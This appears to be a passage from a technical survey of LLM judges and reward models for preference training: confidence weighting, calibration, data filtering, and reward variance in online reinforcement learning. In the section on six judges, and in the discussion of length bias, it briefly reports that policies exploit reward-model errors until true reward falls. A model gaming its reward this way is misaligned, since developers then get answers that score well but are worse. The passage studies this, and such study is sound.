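Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. In the main experiments, conservative DPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. Those experiments used it as label smoothing, which softens every label without regard to the pair. PLC-DPO's weakness is that it relies on the policy's margin to detect wrong labels. If the judge consistently favours long answers and the policy learns to do the same, the wrong labels will agree with that margin and appear correct.

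### CW-PO with a very small judge

Afzali and colleagues tested whether a very small judge could replace most human labelling. They trained reward models with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. They used each model to label the remaining 70%, then trained a larger policy on those labels, with or without confidence weights. For comparison, they trained another policy on the human labels for the same 70%.

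They measure how often a separate reward model scores the trained policy's answer above the answer of the policy before preference training. The table gives averages over four policy sizes in each model family. HH-RLHF contains conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset and policy family | Human labels | Judge labels, unweighted | Judge labels, CW-PO |
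|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| TL;DR, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

The weights improved the average in every row, even though the small judges matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The form of the weight also mattered. On three HH-RLHF datasets with Qwen models, 2(p − 0.5) averaged 72.7% and plain p averaged 69.4%. Plain p gives a pair with equal scores half the weight of a pair the judge is certain about, whereas 2(p − 0.5) gives it no weight.

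Afzali and colleagues also dropped the weights and trained only on the 30% of judge labels with the highest confidence, about a fifth of the original dataset. They describe small, confident subsets like this as substantially better than full human annotation, but the figures clearly support that only for harmlessness.

| Dataset and policy | All human labels | Top 30% of judge labels | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
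| Harmless, OPT-1.3B | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Helpful, OPT-1.3B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| Both, OPT-1.3B | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Harmless, Qwen-7B | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Helpful, Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Both, Qwen-7B | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The reward model that did the scoring may also share preferences with the small reward models that wrote the labels. In the comparison with human labels, the policies also had different starting points, because before preference training one learned to imitate the answers humans chose and the other learned to imitate the answers the judge chose. If the judge's choices gave a weaker starting policy, beating it would be easier. The comparison between weighted and unweighted judge labels is cleaner because both used judge labels throughout, though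 the two methods trained their small judges differently.

Confidence weighting also gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality, as pairing the best answer with the worst does. Some of the gain may therefore come from more informative pairs rather than fewer wrong labels.

### Calibration and order

Keeping the most confident 30% requires only that the judge rank its verdicts correctly by confidence, because any strictly increasing change to the probabilities keeps the same pairs. Soft-label DPO needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate, and DPO-PRO needs them to be at least roughly right, because p is the centre of its range. CW-PO and geometric averaging fall in between, since rescaling the confidence changes the pairs' relative weights but not the direction of any pair's update.

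These requirements call for different measurements. To compute the *expected calibration error*, one groups verdicts by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps. To measure ranking, one computes how often a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence ranks verdicts no better than chance.

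Stated percentages often come close to this. Badshah and colleagues compared several sources of confidence against human preferences. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct verdict has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 75.2% | 0.114 | 45.0% |
| Token probability, one order | 75.2% | 0.234 | 70.4% |
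| Agreement between the two orders | 76.6% | 0.204 | 67.9% |
| Token probability, averaged over orders | 76.6% | 0.174 | 77.7% |

The stated percentage has the lowest calibration error but doesn't help in choosing which labels to trust. In soft-label DPO, it would do little more than smooth all the labels. Averaged token probabilities rank the verdicts best but are still overconfident. Landesberg also found a lower calibration error for stated probabilities (0.12) than for token probabilities (0.27).

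A developer with some human labels can correct token probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds value by a constant T. In the earlier example, T = 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), temperature scaling cut the calibration error of Gemma-2-9B from 0.129 to 0.083. The model's agreement with the majority preference stayed at 80.7%, because dividing by T never changes which answer has the higher probability.

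In soft-label DPO, dividing the judge's log-odds by T has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by T. So if a judge is overconfident by the same factor on every pair, a developer who tunes β on the final results corrects this without measuring it. Tuning β doesn't help if the judge is overconfident only on some kinds of pair.

For methods that need only the order, a labelled sample can set the cutoff. In SCOPE, the developer chooses a maximum error rate α and accepts verdicts above the lowest confidence cutoff for which

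(wrong accepted verdicts) − α · (all accepted verdicts) ≤ −1

on the labelled sample. With α = 0.1, a set of 100 accepted verdicts may contain at most 9 errors. The rule guarantees an expected error rate of at most α if later pairs resemble the labelled ones. On Chatbot Arena, it accepted 58% of Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts with an error rate of 9.9%, compared with 19.8% when the judge had to decide every pair.

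### How judges' confidence compares with their accuracy

LLM judges are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs. Its calibration error was 39 percentage points with stated confidence, 47 with repeated sampling and 45 with token probabilities, so it was poorly calibrated with all three methods. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4% of the pairs and had a calibration error of 12 points with stated confidence.

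A judge's confidence can also be nearly the same on wrong verdicts as on right ones. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, a Gemma judge's average confidence was 0.979 on correct verdicts and 0.964 on incorrect ones, even after pairs on which it contradicted itself were removed. Weights based on those numbers would be nearly equal for all pairs.

When a judge rates each response separately, using the mean of its rating distribution instead of the most probable rating improves the preference probabilities as well as the accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-4o's squared error against human preferences on MT-Bench from 0.145 to 0.097. Much of the benefit came from pairs whose most probable ratings were tied. On such pairs in RewardBench, comparing GPT-4o's mean ratings was 72% accurate, whereas hard labels would have dropped the pairs or decided them at random.

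Written reasoning narrows the distribution of a judge's ratings, and in direct comparisons it almost eliminates the spread. When GPT-4o compared RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. By the time the judge reaches the verdict token, the reasoning has determined the answer, so the "soft" label is almost always 0 or 1. For a small judge, this creates a trade-off between soft labels and accuracy, because reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in direct comparisons from 68.6% to 74.2%.

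Repeated sampling should recover some of the lost uncertainty, since the judge can reach different verdicts when it reasons through the same pair again. In practice the gain may be small. Li and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.137 for Gemma-2-9B with 30 reasoned samples per pair, slightly worse than the 0.129 from token probabilities without sampling. Reasoning reduced the calibration error of the model's stated probabilities from 0.118 to 0.087, so the harm seems to be specific to reading confidence from the verdict tokens. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested the judges only on preference data and did not train policies on the resulting labels.

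### Disagreement among people and doubt about the answer

A judge's probability of 0.7 for answer A can mean that 70% of people prefer A. It can also mean that one answer is definitely better, say because only one of two proofs is valid, and the judge assigns a 70% probability to A being the better one. Soft-label DPO sets the same margin in both cases, and CW-PO gives both pairs the same weight of 0.4.

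The difference matters when the developer decides what to do about low confidence. A stronger judge could move the proof label to 0 or 1, so paying for one makes sense. On the question of taste, even a perfect judge would give 0.7. Giving such pairs little weight reduces the influence of topics people disagree about, which the developer may not want.

Li and colleagues use the first meaning and train judges to state the share of people who would prefer an answer. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the share the judge states and y is 1 if a voter preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. One vote per pair is enough, because the expected reward is highest when p equals the true share. With the same total number of votes, training with this reward on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave better judges than imitation training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. On Gemma-2-9B, squared error against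 the vote shares was 0.076 with the reward and 0.097 with imitation. Most of the voters were Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the vote shares may not match those of a real population.

Average calibration also reveals little about errors that share a cause. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs. On 800, its confidence is 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time. On the other 200, one answer is much longer, and the judge picks it with 0.95 confidence but is right only half the time.

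| Training set | Share of weight on the length-driven pairs | Labels right, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 20% | 66% |
| All pairs, weight 2(p − 0.5) | 36% | 63% |
| Most confident 20% | 100% | 50% |

Errors caused by the judge's length bias all push the policy towards longer answers, whereas random errors partly cancel. Weighting by confidence makes the push stronger. Temperature scaling can't help, because it leaves the length-driven pairs ranked highest by confidence. Averaging over both orders of presentation doesn't help either, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. The developer has to compare confidence with human labels separately for pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, and do the same for any other feature that might sway the judge.

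## Filtering training data: thresholds that mean the same on every prompt

A developer can filter a pool of answers by keeping those that score above a fixed cutoff or by keeping a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, such as the top 30%. A third procedure, *rejection sampling*, keeps the best one or two of several answers to each prompt.

Filtering by a score cutoff or keeping a top fraction compares answers to different prompts, while rejection sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has four answers of true quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a hard prompt has four of quality 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. One judge scores each answer by multiplying its quality by 5 and subtracting 2.5. A second judge gives the same scores, except that its scores on the hard prompt are 3 higher. Both judges have the same Bradley-Terry loss.

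| Procedure | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 0.25 | 4 kept, average quality 0.75 | 8 kept, average quality 0.55 |
| Keep the top half of the dataset | 4 kept, average quality 0.75 | 4 kept, average quality 0.525 |
| Keep the best two answers per prompt | 4 kept, average quality 0.65 | 4 kept, average quality 0.65 |

With the second judge, keeping the top half is worse than choosing at random (0.55), even though the judge orders the answers to each prompt perfectly. With the first judge, both global filters beat rejection sampling, because they can take all four answers from the prompt whose answers are better.

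Scores need the same scale on every prompt, as well as the same zero point. If a judge spreads its scores more widely on one prompt than on others of similar quality, that prompt has too many of the highest scores in the dataset.

### How comparable real scores are

The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix a zero point for each prompt, but the zero points may not be arbitrary in practice, because a single network scores all the prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. The scores were therefore useful for comparing answers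 to different prompts, even though three of the models had trained only on pairwise preferences.

Most of the remaining shortfall came from keeping too many answers to some prompts and too few to others. Keeping the ideal number for each prompt, without changing any model's ranking of the answers, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings too would have added at most another 0.055 points. These figures are upper limits, because only one person rated each answer and no judge could predict the noise in those ratings.

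A judge with higher within-prompt accuracy can be worse at filtering training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the term ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers in its top 30% had ratings 0.118 points lower on average than those in the other model's top 30%.

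A cutoff chosen on one dataset may also keep a very different share of another. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of the increase. Keeping the same top fraction of each dataset instead would control how much data is kept, but the quality of that data could still differ between datasets.

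### Precision and base rates

Even with comparable scores, a filter lets some bad answers through. Let π be the share of candidates that are good, TPR the share of good candidates that the filter keeps (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of bad candidates that it keeps (the false positive rate). The share of kept answers that are good, called *precision*, is

precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

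A filter with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a precision of 90% on prompts where half the candidates are good. Its precision drops to 69% where 20% are good (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)) and to 32% where 5% are good (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)). To reach 90% where 5% are good, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.005 at the same true positive rate.

Passing the filter multiplies the odds that an answer is good by TPR / FPR, which is 9 in this example. A second filter with the same error rates and independent mistakes would multiply them by 9 again, raising precision from 32% to 81% in the 5% case. Real filters share some mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) filtered recorded agent runs by the agent's behaviour, by the outcome, or by both. The resulting models scored 30.66 with the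 behaviour filter, 26.13 with the outcome filter and 53.29 with both. One would expect this pattern if the two filters catch different faults, though the experiment doesn't measure precision.

Developers often know only one of a filter's error rates. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, and it cut one test set from 425 pairs to 313. If 20% of the original pairs were ill-formed, then about 8% of the remaining pairs were still ill-formed, and nearly half of the removed pairs were well-formed.

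The error rates can also change with the task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) found that judges became much less accurate on long agent runs. If long runs also succeed less often, a single cutoff will have low precision on them because of both the judge's errors and the lower success rate.

### Which mistakes cost more

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate every kept answer and has no term that pushes it away from bad ones, so a false positive teaches the policy a mistake. This does more harm than a false negative, which only wastes a good answer that the developer can often replace by sampling again.

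*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) shows the usual pattern. A judge approved 2,322 of 2,999 recorded runs of an agent using websites. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the approved runs succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a web-use benchmark. Training on all the runs gave 37.0%, despite 29% more data.

Approving a whole run can still let bad steps into the training data. In the successful runs that *WebSTAR* (2025) collected, fewer than half of the steps were correct. Training only on the correct steps roughly halved the data but improved results on every task.

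Filtering can do more harm than good when rejected answers are hard to replace. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 reasoning traces on difficult problems, of which only 421 ended in the right answer. Training on all 1,000 gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, while training on the 421 gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Each contest has 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems. The smaller dataset may explain part of the drop, but the filter had also removed mostly long attempts at hard problems.

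A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compared a training set that included wrong traces with one of the same size that used more correct traces instead. The average scores on general reasoning were almost equal, at 43.7 and 43.4. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces could improve reasoning even when every one ended in a wrong answer, and often improved it more than correct traces written by people. A more accurate judge of final answers wouldn't change these results. The filter needs to detect whether a trace is useful to imitate.

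### What a filter does to the mix

Suppose half the candidate answers are to easy prompts, where 50% are good, and half are to hard prompts, where 5% are good. The filter from the precision example keeps 50% of the answers to easy prompts and 14% of the answers to hard ones, so easy prompts grow from half of the dataset to 78%. A perfect filter would keep 50% and 5%, which raises the easy prompts' share to 91%. The policy would then get very little training on hard prompts, even though every judgment was correct.

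Filtering with a judge can also change the mix of prompts in the training data when answer quality doesn't differ between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length. People rated answers to the longer and shorter prompts about equally, but 15 of 17 reward models and judges gave clearly lower scores to answers to the longer prompts. Applying one score threshold to all prompts would therefore remove too many of the long ones.

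The same thing can happen to styles of answer. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers use an unusual style that is just as good as the usual one, but the judge scores the usual style half a standard deviation higher on average. If scores within each style follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of answers, only 9% of those kept use the unusual style. If the trained policy reproduces that share and the developer filters its answers the same way, the share falls below 4%. Rejection sampling has a similar effect, because answers to one prompt can differ in style.

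The resulting damage may appear outside the area the developer is filtering for. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on data for training reasoning models, including one that removed mathematics answers with long paragraphs. The model trained on the filtered data averaged 64.5 on mathematics, against 64.8 for a model trained on a random set of the same size, but it averaged 5.7 on programming, against 14.9.

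### Quotas and calibration

Keeping a fixed number of answers per prompt preserves the mix of prompts but doesn't guarantee quality. If 5% of the policy's answers to a hard prompt are good, a pool of four answers has a 19% chance of containing a good one, and a pool of 16 has a 56% chance. When the pool contains none, the quota forces a bad answer into the dataset even if the judge is perfect. Adding a minimum score solves this but loses some hard prompts, while the quota still stops easy prompts from filling the dataset.

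Scores can also be used to weight sampling rather than to decide what to discard. To build training data for agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) recorded at least one run of every task and distributed the remaining runs among tasks in proportion to a score that reflected each task's difficulty.

Subtracting each prompt's average score to correct for the unknown zero points can make filtering worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the averages from 12 separate reference answers per prompt. The subtraction preserved every within-prompt ranking but lowered the average rating of the top 30% for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some HelpSteer prompts really do have better answers than others, and the subtraction removes that information along with the error. It would remove much less real information on HelpSteer2, where people's ratings barely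 vary between prompts but 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lies between prompts.

A small set of labelled answers is enough to fit a single increasing curve from scores to quality. The curve gives a cutoff a meaning, such as an 80% chance that an answer is good, but it never changes which answers are in the top 30%. To change that, the correction has to depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several corrections of this kind on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The best gained 0.024 points, which could be chance. Training the reward model on average ratings, as in their earlier experiment, worked better than using ratings to correct its scores afterwards.

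Labels also let the developer check precision separately on each type of prompt. If precision is 80%, labelling 200 kept answers to one type of prompt gives an estimate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is easily small enough to detect a difference like the one between 90% and 32% in the earlier example. The developer can then raise the cutoff for the type with lower precision and sample more candidates to replace the answers the filter removes.

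### Filters compared with random selection

Filtering makes a dataset smaller as well as cleaner, so a fair test compares the filtered set with a random set of the same size. *ICLHerd* (2026) notes that random selection is a strong baseline for language model training data.

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from filtering agent data. They collected about 20,000 recorded runs and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade every step for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of evidence and checking of results. They then trained three Qwen3 models on either the 5,000 correct runs with the highest average grades or 5,000 randomly chosen correct runs. The table shows how many of 229 tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts, followed by its average task score.

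| Model size | No extra training | Random 5,000 | Filtered 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 26, 0.285 | 34, 0.326 | 44, 0.410 |
| 30B | 44, 0.439 | 57, 0.479 | 73, 0.569 |
| 80B | 52, 0.505 | 67, 0.551 | 86, 0.637 |

Passing a task also required a good grade from the judge that had selected the training data, which favours the filtered models. The task score, which doesn't include that grade, also rose, so at least some of the improvement is real.

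Guha and colleagues got the opposite result when they filtered answers. An earlier OpenThoughts dataset had kept only mathematics and code answers that passed a correctness check. To test whether such filtering helps, they generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different selections of them. Training on a random 31,600 gave an average benchmark score of 41.6, training on 31,600 that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. They also found no good reason to discard code or science answers, so they left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

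Base rates may explain part of the difference. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. If 80% of them were already good, filtering had little room to improve the set. The filter from the precision example would raise the share of good answers to 97% but discard 26% of the data. ClawTrack's random set also contained only correct runs, but its judge selected for something that correctness doesn't measure.

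Filtering the questions worked better than filtering the answers. For mathematics and code, Guha and colleagues kept questions that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length, which beat random selection by 4 to 6 points. Raoof and colleagues repeated the test for agent tasks, with 10,000 recorded runs in each training set. Training on random tasks gave an average score of 14.1, compared with 15.8 for tasks chosen by a language model's ratings and 17.4 for tasks to which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses. But tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, with a score of 16.0, so some of the gain may be due to an unlucky random sample.

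The benefit of filtering also varies with the amount of data, but studies differ on whether more data increases or reduces it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) selected coding-agent runs by a quality score based on efficiency and style. With 500 or 1,000 runs, the best ones lowered the loss by less than 1% compared with random ones, which could be chance. With 2,000, the difference was 3.6%. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs lowered the loss by 12.7%. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead found that quality mattered most when data was scarce, and that DeepSeek-V3's selections generally beat random ones. With about 66,000 examples, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) found that removing coding runs that failed their tests made almost no difference.

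## Why online reinforcement learning needs spread in the scores

Online reinforcement learning uses the size of every score, whereas a filter uses a score once, to keep or discard an answer. If the policy's answers all get nearly the same score, the updates barely change the policy. This is the main reason a judge that ranks the best answer first can still be poor for training.

### From the scores to the gradient

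Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and let r̄ = Σ π(y) r(y) be the average score. Training follows the gradient of r̄ with respect to the policy's weights. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this gradient is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over the policy's answers. The probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero, and subtracting r̄ from every score changes nothing:

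∇r̄ = E[(r(y) − r̄) · ∇log π(y)].

This is a covariance. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more probable, and the formula averages these directions, weighting each by how far the answer's score lies from the mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the result can't be longer than the product of the two typical sizes:

‖∇r̄‖ ≤ SD(r) · √E‖∇log π(y)‖².

SD(r) is the standard deviation of the scores. The other factor depends only on the policy. *AWPO* (2025) derives a similar bound that replaces this other factor with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters.

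Both averages run over the policy's own answers, weighted by their probability. Suppose a policy gives each of four ordinary answers about 25% of the time, and gives an excellent answer and a nonsensical one once in ten million tries each. A judge ranks all six correctly, scoring the nonsense 0, the ordinary answers 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, and the excellent answer 1. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.29 in a benchmark that contains each answer once, but only about 0.001 over the policy's own answers, some 250 times smaller. Best-of-n with this judge always returns the best answer in the pool, but the judge provides almost no signal for a policy gradient, because the only large score differences involve answers the policy almost never gives.

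A small score gradient limits how much a step can improve true quality as well as the score. A small step of size η changes average true quality by about η ∇q̄ · ∇r̄, which can't exceed η ‖∇q̄‖ ‖∇r̄‖. Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement in the score has a lower bound that grows linearly with the prompt's reward variance. A tabular policy with n equally likely answers shows why one would expect this, since its squared gradient norm is exactly the reward variance divided by n.

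Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that, for policies that write one token at a time, the gradient's length is at most a constant times SD(r)^(2/3). The constant depends on the length of the answer and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each iteration. They also tested GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. In three, many prompts had almost no spread in reward even though the average reward was well below the best possible, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to those prompts.

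Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature, and adding a bonus for more varied output didn't solve this. A short round of supervised training beforehand helped, because it made the policy more likely to produce better answers. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Low reward variance can therefore come from the policy, because even a perfect judge will give similar scores if all the policy's likely answers are about equally bad.

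### Three theorems about training time

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues extend the analysis from the size of one gradient to the length of a training run. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers per prompt.

The first theorem covers language models in general. Take any prompt and any measure of quality, and ask how long training needs to raise the average quality of the answers by a fixed amount. That time is at least a constant times

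(average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. A small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't escape quickly from the flat region.

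This is a minimum, and the true time can be much longer. Compressing all scores a hundredfold cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000, which multiplies the minimum by about 22. In the tabular example with no drift penalty, the same compression made training take 100 times as long. For tabular policies, the proven minimum is instead inversely proportional to the standard deviation, which matches the example.

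The second theorem shows that, for any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge with which training improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate judge with which it improves quickly. The accurate judge ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores all lie between 0 and some tiny number. The inaccurate judge scores one good answer 1 and all the others near 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. If the drift penalty is small, training with this judge still makes the good answer more probable, in a time inversely proportional to that answer's starting probability.

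The same inaccurate judge would be terrible for best-of-n. If the policy gives the good answer 1% of the time, 96% of pools of four don't contain it, and the judge picks the worst answer from those pools. The full version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some judges train a policy quickly and others slowly, but it doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem, also for tabular policies, shows that which of two judges is better depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers. One judge gives +1 to the first and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for the second. If the policy gives the first answer 10% of the time and the second once in a million tries, the reward variance is 0.36 with the first judge and 0.000004 with the second. For a policy with the two probabilities swapped, the variances are swapped too. The theorem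 compares policies with the same average true quality, so the reversal doesn't depend on one policy being better.

### Six judges and one policy

Razin and colleagues then tested these ideas in ordinary training, with sampled gradients. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, after supervised training on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and answers. The gold judge was a reward model called ArmoRM. They trained five reward models on gold-labelled pairs, varying only the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself (100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%). The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. The sixth judge was the compressed gold judge described earlier, which keeps every ranking but shrinks the scores on half of the prompts. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the other sampled answers as the baseline.

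| Judge | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold judge raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate judges did. Even without compression, the gold judge's scores had lower variance than those of any of the five trained models. In the first couple of epochs, training with a trained model could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training the advantage reversed, as true reward levelled off sooner with the trained models and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors. Early speed still matters because developers often stop after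 a few epochs to limit this exploitation.

After one epoch, true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. Its correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both kinds of answers.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With six judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy are themselves almost perfectly correlated (0.999), so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Only the compressed judge separates them. It is a fair test of the theory, but Razin and colleagues compressed its scores deliberately.

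They repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B, changing one or two things each time. The table gives correlations with the gain after one epoch.

| Set-up | Variance and the judge's own score | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Variance and accuracy averaged, and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
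| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold judge | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance predicts well how fast the judge's own score rises, as the theory implies. Alone, it predicts true gain only weakly in all the set-ups except the first. Variance and accuracy together predict true gain well in four of the five set-ups.

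The exception is the set-up with supervised training on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues attribute it to a lack of variety in the variances, which range only from 0.69 to 0.76 across the five trained models. But the compressed judge's variance there was only 0.16. If such low variance had severely limited the true gain, the correlation between variance and true gain would have been much higher than 0.26. Compression must therefore have reduced the gain only modestly there, at least in the first epoch.

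The experiments also suggest that training the reward model on pairs of the policy's own answers increases the spread. For Pythia-2.8B, replacing UltraFeedback pairs with these pairs raised the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.630 and on-policy accuracy by 7 points. A benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would not have shown this improvement, because it ranks the reward model trained only on the policy's answers last.

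### The best judge changes with the starting policy

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six starting policies for two epochs. The first row gives each reward model's score on the original RewardBench, and the other rows give the increase in true reward. "SFT" marks policies that had supervised training on UltraFeedback first.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
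|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the best result for four of the six policies, so the benchmark was somewhat informative. But that model came third for Pythia-1B, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scored 16 points lower on RewardBench, was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four results lie within 0.008 of each other, and the standard deviation across three runs was about 0.007 for most of them.

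Differences in reward variance explain only some of these reversals. On Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B has the same on-policy accuracy as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (73.7%) and more variance (0.600 against 0.562), so its better result fits the theory. On Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B is slightly ahead on both measures, but its true gain was smaller (0.131 against 0.167). On Pythia-1B, the best result came from GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which has the lowest variance of the four reward models. The experiment is good evidence that a developer should test a judge with the policy it will train, but it doesn't establish that variance and accuracy are enough to predict which one will give the best result.

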